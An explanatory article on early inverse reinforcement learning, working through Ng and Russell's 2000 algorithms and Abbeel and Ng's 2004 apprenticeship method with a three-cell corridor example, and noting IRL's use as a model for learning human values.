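# Recovering a reward and then planning: the two-step structure of early inverse reinforcement learning and its use as a model for learning human values

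## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why look for a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that maximises a given reward, a numerical score for how well things are going. IRL instead searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, usually a record of a skilled person doing a task. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for the problem in 2000. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng turned it into a way of teaching machines by demonstration, in which the machine infers the expert's reward and then computes the best behaviour for it. AI safety researchers later adopted this two-step design as a model of how a machine might learn what humans value.

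### States, actions, rewards and planning

Both kinds of learning need a common description of the task, and nearly everyone uses the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one;
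- a reward function, which gives each state (or each state and action) a number.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

A small example is a robot in a corridor of three cells in a row, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The cells are the states, and the actions are left and right. A move into a wall leaves the robot in place. Each action always has the same result in a given cell, but a real robot's wheel might slip one time in ten, and the transition probabilities would include that chance. The discount factor is 0.9. For now, we assume the reward is 1 in cell 3 and 0 in the other two.

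A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. "Always go right" is a policy. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the discounted total of reward that the agent collects on average when it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A robot that starts in cell 1 and always goes right collects 0, then 0, then 1 on every step after that. Its discounted total is 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 + ... = 8.1. The total is 9 if it starts in cell 2 and 10 if it starts in cell 3. A robot that starts in cell 3 and always goes left collects 1 once and nothing afterwards.

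Planning means computing the best policy for a given reward. One classic method is Ronald Howard's policy iteration of 1960, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as alternating between two operations. The first works out the value of every state under the current policy. The second changes the action in each state to whichever one now promises most. Starting from "always left", the corridor takes two rounds of changes:

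| Action in cells 1, 2, 3 | Value of cell 1 | Value of cell 2 | Value of cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left, left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| left, right, right | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| right, right, right | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

At first only cell 3 has any value, so the action changes to "right" in cells 2 and 3. A change in cell 1 gains nothing yet, because staying there and moving to cell 2 both lead to a value of 0. Once cell 2 has a value of 9, the action in cell 1 changes too, and after that no change helps. The values in the last row satisfy Bellman's equation, which defines the best achievable value $V^*$ of each state in terms of the states that can follow it:

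$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')$$

The arithmetic takes a minute for three cells, but in large problems it is the part that takes the most computation. Rawat and Rust note that each exact evaluation of a policy takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of states. This is one reason people use reinforcement learning, which approximates the answer by trial and error and can work without the transition probabilities being written down. "Planning" covers both exact calculation and reinforcement learning.

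### Two steps

If we replace the reward in the description with an expert who always goes right, an observer who watches from the start sees the cells 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on. IRL is the problem of finding a reward that explains such a record. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) made a slightly weaker assumption, that the expert tries to maximise some reward but does not necessarily succeed. In that paper, apprenticeship learning is the wider task of learning to do something from an expert's demonstrations, and IRL is one way to do it.

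The recover-then-plan structure looks like this:

- **Inputs:** the MDP without its reward, and recorded demonstrations. Usually the designer also supplies a list of features, meaning measurable properties of a state (such as "in the middle lane") on which the reward may depend.
- **Step 1:** infer a reward that makes sense of the demonstrations.
- **Step 2:** plan for that reward.
- **Output:** a policy for the machine to follow.

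These inputs give the learner a lot of information. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the classical set-up, in which the learner can observe the state completely and knows every transition probability in advance, so only the reward is missing. Jordan Alexander (2018) points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* that once step 1 has supplied the reward, what remains is a standard reinforcement learning problem.

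In the corridor, step 1 might return "1 in cell 3, 0 elsewhere", though many other rewards also make going right the best policy. Step 2 would then return "always go right", which is what the expert was already doing. So why look for a reward at all?

### Rewards that nobody could write down

One reason to look for a reward is that engineers already needed rewards and had trouble specifying them. Rawat and Rust observe that chess has a clear reward, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, which a program can use to play itself millions of times. Driving has no such ready-made reward. Abbeel and Ng list what a highway driver has to balance, including a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, staying away from the curb and very far from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. These goals are easy to name but hard to weigh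 against each other, such as deciding how much extra following distance is worth one more lane change. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither was confident of being able to write down the reward for "driving well".

They add in a half-joking footnote that the reward may still be easy to state in English, since what a driver really maximises is perhaps "personal happiness". It is harder to write happiness as a function of the problem's states (positions, speeds and lanes) so that a reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. Someone can therefore know what a task is for and still be unable to give a machine a number for each situation.

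Engineers guessed some weights, computed or trained the policy, watched what it did, then adjusted the weights and tried again until the behaviour looked right. Abbeel and Ng call this manual tweaking and consider it a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning. They base this on conversations with engineers in industry and their own work on several robots, and they don't measure how much time the tweaking took. Their 2011 reference article, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning*, repeats the complaint.

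Suppose a designer wants the corridor robot to reach cell 3 and stay there, and adds a reward of 2 in cell 2 to encourage progress. The best policy is now to shuttle between cells 2 and 3 forever. Starting from cell 3, that collects about 14.7, while staying put collects 10. The designer sees the robot going back and forth, lowers the bonus, and runs it again. With only three cells, anyone can find the fault by hand. Arora and Doshi give a more realistic case, a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might reward actions that bring the car's speed closer to that of the neighbouring traffic and penalise actions that do the opposite. This reward captures one aspect of a good merge but leaves out the gaps in front and behind, so the designer has to keep tuning it.

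Driving instructors teach teenagers by demonstrating how to drive, not by listing reward weights. If a machine could also learn the weights by watching, people wouldn't need to adjust them by hand.

### Why not copy the actions?

A program can also learn from demonstrations without inferring a reward. In behavioural cloning, it learns a rule for choosing an action in each state from examples that pair a state with the action the expert took there. This is supervised learning, the same technique used to train programs to label photographs. According to Abbeel and Ng, most work on apprenticeship learning before 2004 took this approach. Their examples include Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN of 1989, a neural network that steered a road vehicle.

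Cloning needs no transition probabilities and no planning. It doesn't need a skilled expert either, since, as Rawat and Rust note, one can fit a rule to somebody's choices without assuming that the choices are optimal. IRL needs both transition probabilities and planning, and it has to assume that the behaviour serves some goal, because otherwise there would be no goal to infer.

Cloning doesn't explain what to do in states the expert never visited. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with a crude version of cloning that repeats the expert's action in any state where it has seen the expert and picks at random everywhere else. If the expert in the corridor started in cell 2, the record contains no action for cell 1, so a robot running this program moves at random there. A planner with the reward "1 in cell 3" and a map of the corridor goes right. Better cloning methods generalise from nearby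 states instead of guessing, but highway driving keeps producing new configurations of cars, and a small steering error can put the machine in a position that a competent driver never gets into, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover.

Copying the expert's path instead of the expert's actions does not help much either. Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal did this with a robot arm in 1997, using a reward that penalised the squared distance from the demonstrated motion. Abbeel and Ng call this work an exception in the cloning literature because it used a reward, but they explain that the method would fail on a highway because the traffic is different each time, so another vehicle may be in the demonstrated path.

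The general argument for learning the reward is that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ...". Alexander quotes this phrase from Ng and Russell, and Abbeel and Ng use it again in 2004. Succinctness, robustness and transferability are separate properties.

Calling a reward *succinct* means that it is short to write down. In one of Abbeel and Ng's test problems, a grid of 128 by 128 cells, 64 numbers define the reward, and most of them are zero. A policy for the same grid has to specify an action for each of 16,384 cells. The reward's shorter length depends on somebody having chosen the 64 features well. In the corridor, the policy "always go right" is as short as any reward.

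*Robust* means that the definition still holds after small disturbances. Arora and Doshi, who credit the point to Russell, give the example of a change in how noisy the agent's movements are. A policy tuned to the old noise may become unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward stays the same because what counts as a good outcome has not changed, so one can plan again with it to get a new policy.

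*Transferable* is the most ambitious of the three, because it covers larger changes: a new place, or a machine with a different body. If someone rewires the corridor robot so that the command "right" drives it left, a cloned policy keeps issuing "right". Starting in cell 3, the robot rolls back to cell 1 and collects 1 in total. A planner that still has the reward and has a correct model of the new wiring issues "left" everywhere and collects 10, but it must be given that model or learn it by trial.

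Rawat and Rust describe a route-planning system that Matt Barnes and colleagues built for Google Maps. It inferred travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL. A preference for fast, flat or scenic roads applies to any pair of places, including pairs that no past trip connected, for which a list of past trips would be little use. The learned reward has 360 million parameters, however, so it is not very succinct.

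Abbeel and Ng fairly describe the phrase as a presupposition on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests, rather than a finding, and say that, given this presupposition, learning the reward "seems natural". The presupposition is a good reason to want the expert's reward, but it is no evidence that step 1 will recover it. A reward that merely fits the demonstrations may produce quite different behavior once the wiring changes.

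### Explaining behaviour, and some older relatives

IRL was meant to explain natural behaviour as well as to teach machines. Histories of the field usually start with a three-page abstract from a learning theory conference, Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell suggested there that IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify directly. Two years later, Ng and Russell named both uses: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding out which reward a natural system is optimising. Biologists had already been doing something similar by hand. Abbeel and Ng mention work from the 1980s that explained the complicated limb movements of primates by assuming that the movement is as smooth as possible. IRL offered a way to find such principles from data instead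 of guessing them.

Control theorists had posed the question much earlier. Optimal control asks for the best way to steer a system, given the cost of each outcome. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman turned this around and asked when a given steering rule is optimal for some cost. He found a necessary and sufficient condition for the case of linear systems with quadratic costs, as *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) recounts. The name for this is inverse optimal control, and many people use it interchangeably with IRL. (Not everyone does. Arora and Doshi reserve it for learning the expert's policy, which is close to the opposite.)

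Economists approached the same problem separately. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces their approach to work in the 1970s on inferring people's utility functions, including Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of how firms' demand for labour changes over time. In 1987, John Rust, co-author of the 2026 survey, extended the approach to people making a sequence of choices under uncertainty. The resulting field, dynamic discrete choice, uses the same MDPs as IRL, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields' formulas are closely related.

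Economists have their own version of the transferability argument. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model that only summarises past behaviour will mislead anyone who uses it to predict the effect of a reform. Rawat and Rust illustrate this with Danish car taxes, which have long been among the highest in the world and have hardly varied, so there is no record of how Danes behave under low ones. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same owners would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions.

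This use is more demanding than Abbeel and Ng's. If a robot only has to drive as well as its teacher on the same roads, a wrong reward is acceptable as long as the resulting policy works. That is not enough for an economist predicting the effect of a new tax in Denmark. Cao and colleagues point out that valid predictions for a changed environment may require the specific rewards people actually face, rather than just any rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

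## How did the 2000 algorithms compute a reward from behaviour?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell started with the easiest version of the problem, where the observer knows every transition probability and the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in states it never visited. This let them describe exactly which rewards make the policy optimal. Many rewards do, so they added a rule for choosing one. They then adapted the method to problems with too many states to list, and finally to an observer who has only recordings of the expert.

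### When does a reward explain the expert?

It helps to rename the actions so that the expert's choice is called $a_1$ in every state. In the corridor, $a_1$ is "right" in all three cells. If the expert went left in one cell, we would swap the two labels there, and nothing else about the problem would change.

Each action $a$ has a table of transition probabilities, the matrix $P_a$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the chance of landing in state $j$ after taking action $a$ in state $i$. For the corridor, the two tables are

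$$P_{\text{right}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad P_{\text{left}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Write $R$ for the column of rewards, one number per state, and $V$ for the column of values under the expert's policy. Bellman's equation loses its maximum here, because the policy already fixes the action, and becomes $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, solve this for $V$:

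$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the inverse always exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. The inverse looks forbidding but has a simple meaning. It equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, so the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the discounted number of visits that an expert who starts in state $i$ will make to state $j$. In the corridor it is

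$$(I - 0.9\,P_{\text{right}})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 8.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row describes an expert who starts in cell 1, spends one step there, passes through cell 2 and then stays in cell 3 forever. The visit to cell 2 counts as 0.9 of a visit because it comes a step later. With a reward of 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, the values are 8.1, 9 and 10, as they were under policy iteration.

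A policy is optimal when the expert could not do better in any state by switching to another action. The reward of the current state is the same whichever action the expert takes, so the comparison depends only on the expected value of the next state. Action $a_1$ is therefore best everywhere when $P_{a_1} V \geq P_a V$ holds in every row, for every other action $a$. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

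$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } a \neq a_1$$

They proved that the policy is optimal if and only if the reward satisfies it. Each row is a gap between two actions, measuring how much more the expert can expect from the next step onwards by taking $a_1$ instead of $a$. With unknown rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the corridor has three gaps:

- in cell 1, $-r_1 + 0.1r_2 + 0.9r_3$;
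- in cell 2, $-r_1 - 0.9r_2 + 1.9r_3$;
- in cell 3, $r_3 - r_2$.

A reward explains "always go right" if none of these gaps is negative. With the designer's bonus of 2 in cell 2 and a reward of 1 in cell 3, the gaps are 1.1, 0.1 and −1. The negative gap is in cell 3, where that robot turned back, so this reward doesn't explain always going right.

### Almost anything passes

If every reward is zero, then every value and every gap is zero, so the condition holds. This is true for any policy in any problem, because the agent cannot do better by acting differently. Zhu and colleagues point out that any constant reward satisfies the condition for the same reason. In the corridor, the coefficients in each gap add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three rewards leaves every gap unchanged.

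One remedy is to require every gap to be strictly positive, so that the expert's policy is the only optimal one. According to Skanda Vaidyanath's review of the 2000 paper, Ng and Russell did not think this was enough because it rules out the zero reward but not rewards arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a reward of 0.001 in cell 3 and nothing elsewhere makes "always go right" the only optimal policy.

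In a less trivial example, the expert's true reward is 0.8 in cell 1, 0 in cell 2 and 1 in cell 3. The gaps are 0.1, 1.1 and 1, so this expert also always goes right, even though cell 1 is nearly as rewarding as cell 3. Nothing in the record distinguishes this expert from one who only cares about cell 3.

Some policies have the opposite problem. An expert might stay in cell 1, go right from cell 2 and go left from cell 3. The condition then requires cell 1 to be worth at least as much as cell 2, cell 2 at least as much as cell 3, and cell 3 at least as much as cell 1. All three values must therefore be equal, which only a constant reward achieves. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify problems mainly by whether any reward makes the expert's policy strictly best. If one does, infinitely many do, even if we count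 rewards that differ only in scale as one.

Zhu and colleagues expect this problem in real records of behaviour. An animal in an experiment may pursue one subgoal after another, and if no single reward fits the whole sequence, the method is likely to return zero. They therefore divide the record into stretches, one per subgoal, and fit a separate reward to each, applying the condition only to the states visited in that stretch. This requires knowing where to divide the record. In their demonstration, in which a "greedy snake" chases a moving reward around a grid, they gave the program the dividing points in advance.

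### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell chose among the surviving rewards with two rules of thumb. They preferred rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, so that any single departure from the policy is costly. They also preferred small rewards, on the grounds that these are simpler. Together these give the following problem:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i} \min_{a \neq a_1} \left[(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R\right]_i \; - \; \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$$

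subject to the optimality condition and to $|R_i| \leq R_{\max}$ in every state. The square bracket with subscript $i$ is the gap in state $i$, and taking the minimum over the other actions picks out the next best one. The term $\lVert R \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and $\lambda$ is a number, set by the designer, that says how heavily to penalise them. The bound $R_{\max}$ is necessary because doubling every reward doubles every gap, so without a bound the best answer could be infinitely large.

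This problem can be written as a linear program, with a few extra variables if needed to handle the minimum and the absolute values. In a linear program, the objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns, so standard software can find the best solution efficiently without getting stuck at a local optimum. At this stage the observer inverts one matrix and solves one optimisation problem, without doing any planning.

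In the corridor there is only one alternative action, so the minimum drops out and the three gaps simply add up to $-2r_1 - 1.8r_2 + 3.8r_3$. Let the rewards range from −1 to 1. Setting $r_1$ to −1 adds 2 to the total and costs $\lambda$, so it is worth doing as long as $\lambda$ is below 2. Setting $r_2$ to −1 adds 1.8, and setting $r_3$ to 1 adds 3.8, at the same cost. The solution therefore changes as $\lambda$ passes 1.8, 2 and 3.8:

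| Penalty λ | Reward in cells 1, 2, 3 | Gaps in cells 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | −1, −1, 1 | 1.8, 3.8, 2 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 1.9, 2.9, 1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.9, 1.9, 1 |
| above 3.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The expert did the same thing in every row. Only the penalty, which the designer chose, changed. The designer also chose to prefer wide gaps. Someone who always goes right will do so whether a wrong turn reduces the reward by 0.1 or 4, so the demonstrations contain no information about how wide the gaps should be.

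No value of $\lambda$ returns the reward of the expert who gets 0.8 in cell 1, because any positive reward there lowers the objective. This doesn't matter as long as the corridor stays the same. But if a wall separated cells 2 and 3, that expert would go to cell 1 and stay there, while a robot with the reward (−1, 0, 1) would go to cell 2 and push against the wall. A robot with either of the other two nonzero rewards would be indifferent between cells 1 and 2.

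There is always a threshold for $\lambda$ above which the program returns a reward of zero everywhere. Arthur Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Vaidyanath both relay the suggestion that the designer choose a value just below it, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the threshold, which gives 3.8 for the corridor, and recommend finding a suitable $\lambda$ by repeated bisection. Just below 3.8, the program returns (0, 0, 1), the reward assumed in the corridor example. It recovers the assumed reward here because that reward is about as simple as a reward can be.

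Other reasonable choices produce different rewards. If the designer knows that rewards are never negative, a constraint Zhu and colleagues allow, the program returns (0, 0, 1) for every $\lambda$ below 3.8. Komanduru and Honorio describe Ng and Russell's criteria as choices made to get a unique solution, and they propose a different program. It requires every gap to be at least 1 and then makes the rewards as small as possible. For the corridor, it returns (−0.1, 0, 1), which is not in the table.

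### Too many states to list

One reward per state is not a workable scheme for a car whose position and speed vary continuously. For such problems, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \alpha_j\,\phi_j(s)$$

The designer supplies the $d$ features $\phi_j$, and the algorithm looks for their weights $\alpha_j$, each between −1 and 1. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expert's value is $V = \alpha_1 V_1 + \dots + \alpha_d V_d$, where $V_j$ is the expert's value when $\phi_j$ alone is the reward. The gaps are therefore still linear in the weights, and a linear program works as long as another routine can approximate each $V_j$.

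An infinite state space has infinitely many gaps, so the algorithm checks only a large finite sample of states. The features may also be too crude to express any reward that explains the expert's behaviour. Suppose the only feature in the corridor is "at an end", which is 1 in cells 1 and 3 and 0 in cell 2. With weight $\alpha$, the gaps in cells 1, 2 and 3 are $-0.1\alpha$, $0.9\alpha$ and $\alpha$. A positive weight makes the gap negative in cell 1 and a negative weight makes it negative in cells 2 and 3, so only a weight of zero passes in all three.

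Ng and Russell dropped the condition as a strict requirement and penalised violations instead. Positive gaps count at face value and negative gaps count double, a factor that Fischer notes they chose heuristically. In the example, a weight of 1 now scores −0.2 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.7, the highest score available. But the resulting reward no longer fully explains the expert's behaviour. With 1 at both ends of the corridor, a planner that starts in cell 1 stays there and collects 10, because going right would bring only 9.1. The planner would therefore depart from the expert's behaviour on the first step because of how the features were chosen.

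### Learning from recordings

Both of these methods need the expert's complete policy. Ng and Russell thought it more realistic for the observer to have only a finite set of trajectories, each a record of the states the expert passed through. For this case they no longer needed explicit transition probabilities, but, as Vaidyanath explains, they did assume a way to simulate any policy and a planner that works for any reward.

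Without the full policy, the observer cannot compute a gap in every state. It is still possible to compare totals from the starting state. For each feature, the algorithm adds up the discounted amounts along a recorded trajectory, $\phi_i(s_0) + \gamma\phi_i(s_1) + \gamma^2\phi_i(s_2) + \dots$, and averages over the recordings. (Abbeel and Ng later built their own method on these averages and named them feature expectations.) A weighted sum of them estimates what the expert collects under any candidate reward. A good candidate is one under which the expert collects more than other policies do. There are far too many other policies to try them all, so the algorithm builds up a list as it goes:

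1. Put one randomly chosen policy on the list.
2. Use a linear program to find the weights for which the expert's total exceeds the totals of the listed policies by as much as possible, adding up the differences and again counting negative ones double.
3. Plan for the reward that these weights define.
4. Add the resulting policy to the list and go back to step 2, stopping when the reward seems satisfactory.

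In the corridor with one feature per cell, suppose the expert starts in cell 1 and the first policy on the list is "always left". The expert's discounted visits to the three cells are 1, 0.9 and 8.1, compared with 10, 0 and 0 for "always left". The weights that separate these two policies most are −1, 1 and 1. Under that reward, shuttling between cells 2 and 3 is exactly as good as staying in cell 3. If the planner returns the shuttling policy, with visits of about 1, 4.7 and 4.3, the next linear program looks for weights that separate the expert from both policies. The weights become −1, −1 and 1, which makes "always right" the only optimal policy.

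But the two policies tied in the first round, so the planner could have returned "always right" instead. That policy would have matched the expert immediately, another round would have produced the same weights, and the search would have ended with a reward of 1 in cell 2. The reward the algorithm attributes to the expert can therefore depend on how the planner breaks ties.

This algorithm plans as part of recovering the reward, rather than afterwards. Each round of reward recovery includes one planning step, which requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Parr (2024), in the university lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, judges the proposal not very practical or efficient, but still an important first step.

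### Tests on grids and a mountain car

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small problems where they knew the true reward and could compare it with the recovered one. The simplest was a 5 by 5 grid with a reward in a single square, in which moves usually but not always go where the agent intends. The Gradient reproduces the results. As in the corridor, the recovered reward becomes simpler as $\lambda$ increases.

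Ng and Russell tested the algorithm for continuous states on the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal. They built the recovered reward from 26 bell-shaped features of position alone, and it captured the structure of the true reward. They tested the trajectory-based algorithm on a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1 in which each move carries the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus some noise. The true reward was 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else, and the algorithm produced reasonable solutions.

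These tests showed that the algorithms run and can find a sensible answer. They also suited the method, because a penalty on the size of the reward favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, and the true reward in the 5 by 5 grid was of this kind.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger grid, 16 by 16, with five actions and a 10 per cent chance of a random move. With $\lambda$ set to 2, the linear program took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered reward and the true one was 0.85, where 1 would mean that they were identical up to scale and a random reward would score around 0. The best policy for the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94 per cent of states. The disagreements are probably due to ties. The constraints ensure that the expert's policy is optimal under the recovered reward, but they allow a gap of zero between the expert's action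 and another, so a planner may pick the other one.

Gaps at or near zero cause more serious trouble when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Komanduru and Honorio generated random problems with five states and five actions, and others with seven of each, and sampled transitions from them. They then computed a reward from the estimated probabilities and checked whether the expert's policy was optimal for that reward under the true ones. Their own program, which requires a minimum gap, succeeded almost every time once it had about as many samples as their theory required. Ng and Russell's program succeeded far less often. It maximises the sum of the gaps, so it can leave an individual gap at zero if doing so increases the total, and then a small error in the estimates is enough to make the expert's action suboptimal under the true probabilities. The discount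 factor in these problems was only 0.1, so the experts gave very little weight to future rewards, and the size of the difference may not carry over to other problems.

Ng and Russell listed several extensions for future work. According to Vaidyanath, they wanted to allow for noise in what the expert perceives and does. For behaviour that is far from optimal, they hoped to find rewards that are at least consistent within particular regions of the state space. They also wanted rewards that are easy to learn from, which the simplest rewards may not be. The simplest reward for the corridor is (0, 0, 1), but a robot that learns by trial and error gets no signal from it until it reaches cell 3. With (−1, 0, 1), the robot's reward rises from −1 to 0 as soon as it steps right from cell 1.

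## How did the 2004 apprenticeship algorithm combine reward and planning?

Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded behavior alternated between fitting a reward and planning for it, and stopped when the reward seemed satisfactory. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng kept this alternation but changed the goal to finding a policy that earns about as much as the expert's, whatever the expert's reward is. This let them prove how many rounds and demonstrations are enough without claiming to have found the expert's reward.

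### Feature expectations

The reward is again a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The designer supplies the $k$ features in $\phi$, each between 0 and 1. For driving, one feature might be 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise. The true weights $w$ are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

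$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The weights are constants, so they factor out of the average, and the policy's value from its starting state is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The $k$ numbers in $\mu(\pi)$ therefore determine the policy's value under every reward of this form.

With one feature per cell, the feature expectations in the corridor are the discounted visits to each cell. A robot that starts in cell 1 and always takes the same action in the same cell can behave in only four ways:

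| Behaviour from cell 1 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in cell 1 ("always left") | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttle between cells 1 and 2 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Shuttle between cells 2 and 3 | 1 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Go to cell 3 and stay ("always right") | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

A robot can also mix policies by tossing a coin once, before it starts, and following the chosen policy for the whole run. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of the individual policies. An even mixture of "always left" and "always right" has feature expectations of (5.5, 0.45, 4.05).

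Abbeel and Ng estimate the expert's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, from recordings, as the 2000 algorithm did. The estimate requires the states the expert passed through but not the actions the expert took.

### Why matching the expert is enough

Suppose the feature expectations of some policy $\tilde\pi$ lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Then for every allowed $w$,

$$\left| w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E \right| \;\leq\; \lVert w \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E \rVert_2 \;\leq\; 1 \cdot \varepsilon$$

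The first step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second step uses the limit on the weights, since a vector has length at most 1 if the absolute values of its entries add up to at most 1. The bound holds for every $w$ within this limit, so the learner doesn't need to know the true one.

For example, suppose the expert always goes right, and a robot does the same except in one run out of eighteen, when it stays in cell 1. The robot's feature expectations are (1.5, 0.85, 7.65), about 0.67 away from the expert's. If the expert's reward is 1 in cell 3, the robot earns 0.45 less than the expert. If the reward is 1 in cell 1, it earns 0.5 more. No allowed reward can make the difference larger than about 0.67.

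This guarantee holds in full only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs slightly from the closest such sum, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the difference. But if the designer leaves pedestrians out of the features, a learner can match the expert on every feature and still drive too close to pedestrians. The guarantee also applies only when the learner acts in the same environment as the expert, so it doesn't cover a change such as a new wall in a corridor.

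### The loop

The remaining problem is to find a policy that matches. The first version of the algorithm, the max-margin method, runs the same loop as the 2000 algorithm for recordings: fit weights, plan for them, add the new policy to the list and repeat. It differs in how it chooses the weights and when it stops. It looks for the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, and it stops once that margin is at most $\varepsilon$. In symbols, the margin is

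$$t = \max_{\lVert w \rVert_2 \leq 1} \; \min_{j} \; w \cdot \left(\mu_E - \mu^{(j)}\right)$$

where $j$ runs over the policies on the list. The minimum means that only the expert's closest rival counts, whereas the linear program of 2000 added up the differences. The limit on the length of $w$ turns the problem into a quadratic program, which standard software can also solve. It is the same problem that a support vector machine solves when it looks for the boundary that separates two groups of points with the widest gap. Here one group contains only the expert, and the other contains all the policies found so far.

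In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes fitting the weights as training a classifier to tell the expert from the learner, and planning as searching for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert. He prefers the word "classifier" to "reward function" because it is less loaded. The difference between the two matters when the learner cannot do everything the expert does. If a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star and the program cannot learn how, the classifier may learn to label whoever collects a star as human. A program trained on this rule may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem by assuming a planner that finds the best policy for any reward.

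Their second version, the projection method, needs no quadratic program during the loop. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far. The weights are simply the difference between the expert and this point, $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. After planning for $w$, the algorithm draws a line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's feature expectations and moves to the point on the line that lies closest to the expert:

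$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu + \alpha\left(\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{(\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E - \bar\mu)}{\lVert \mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu \rVert_2^2}$$

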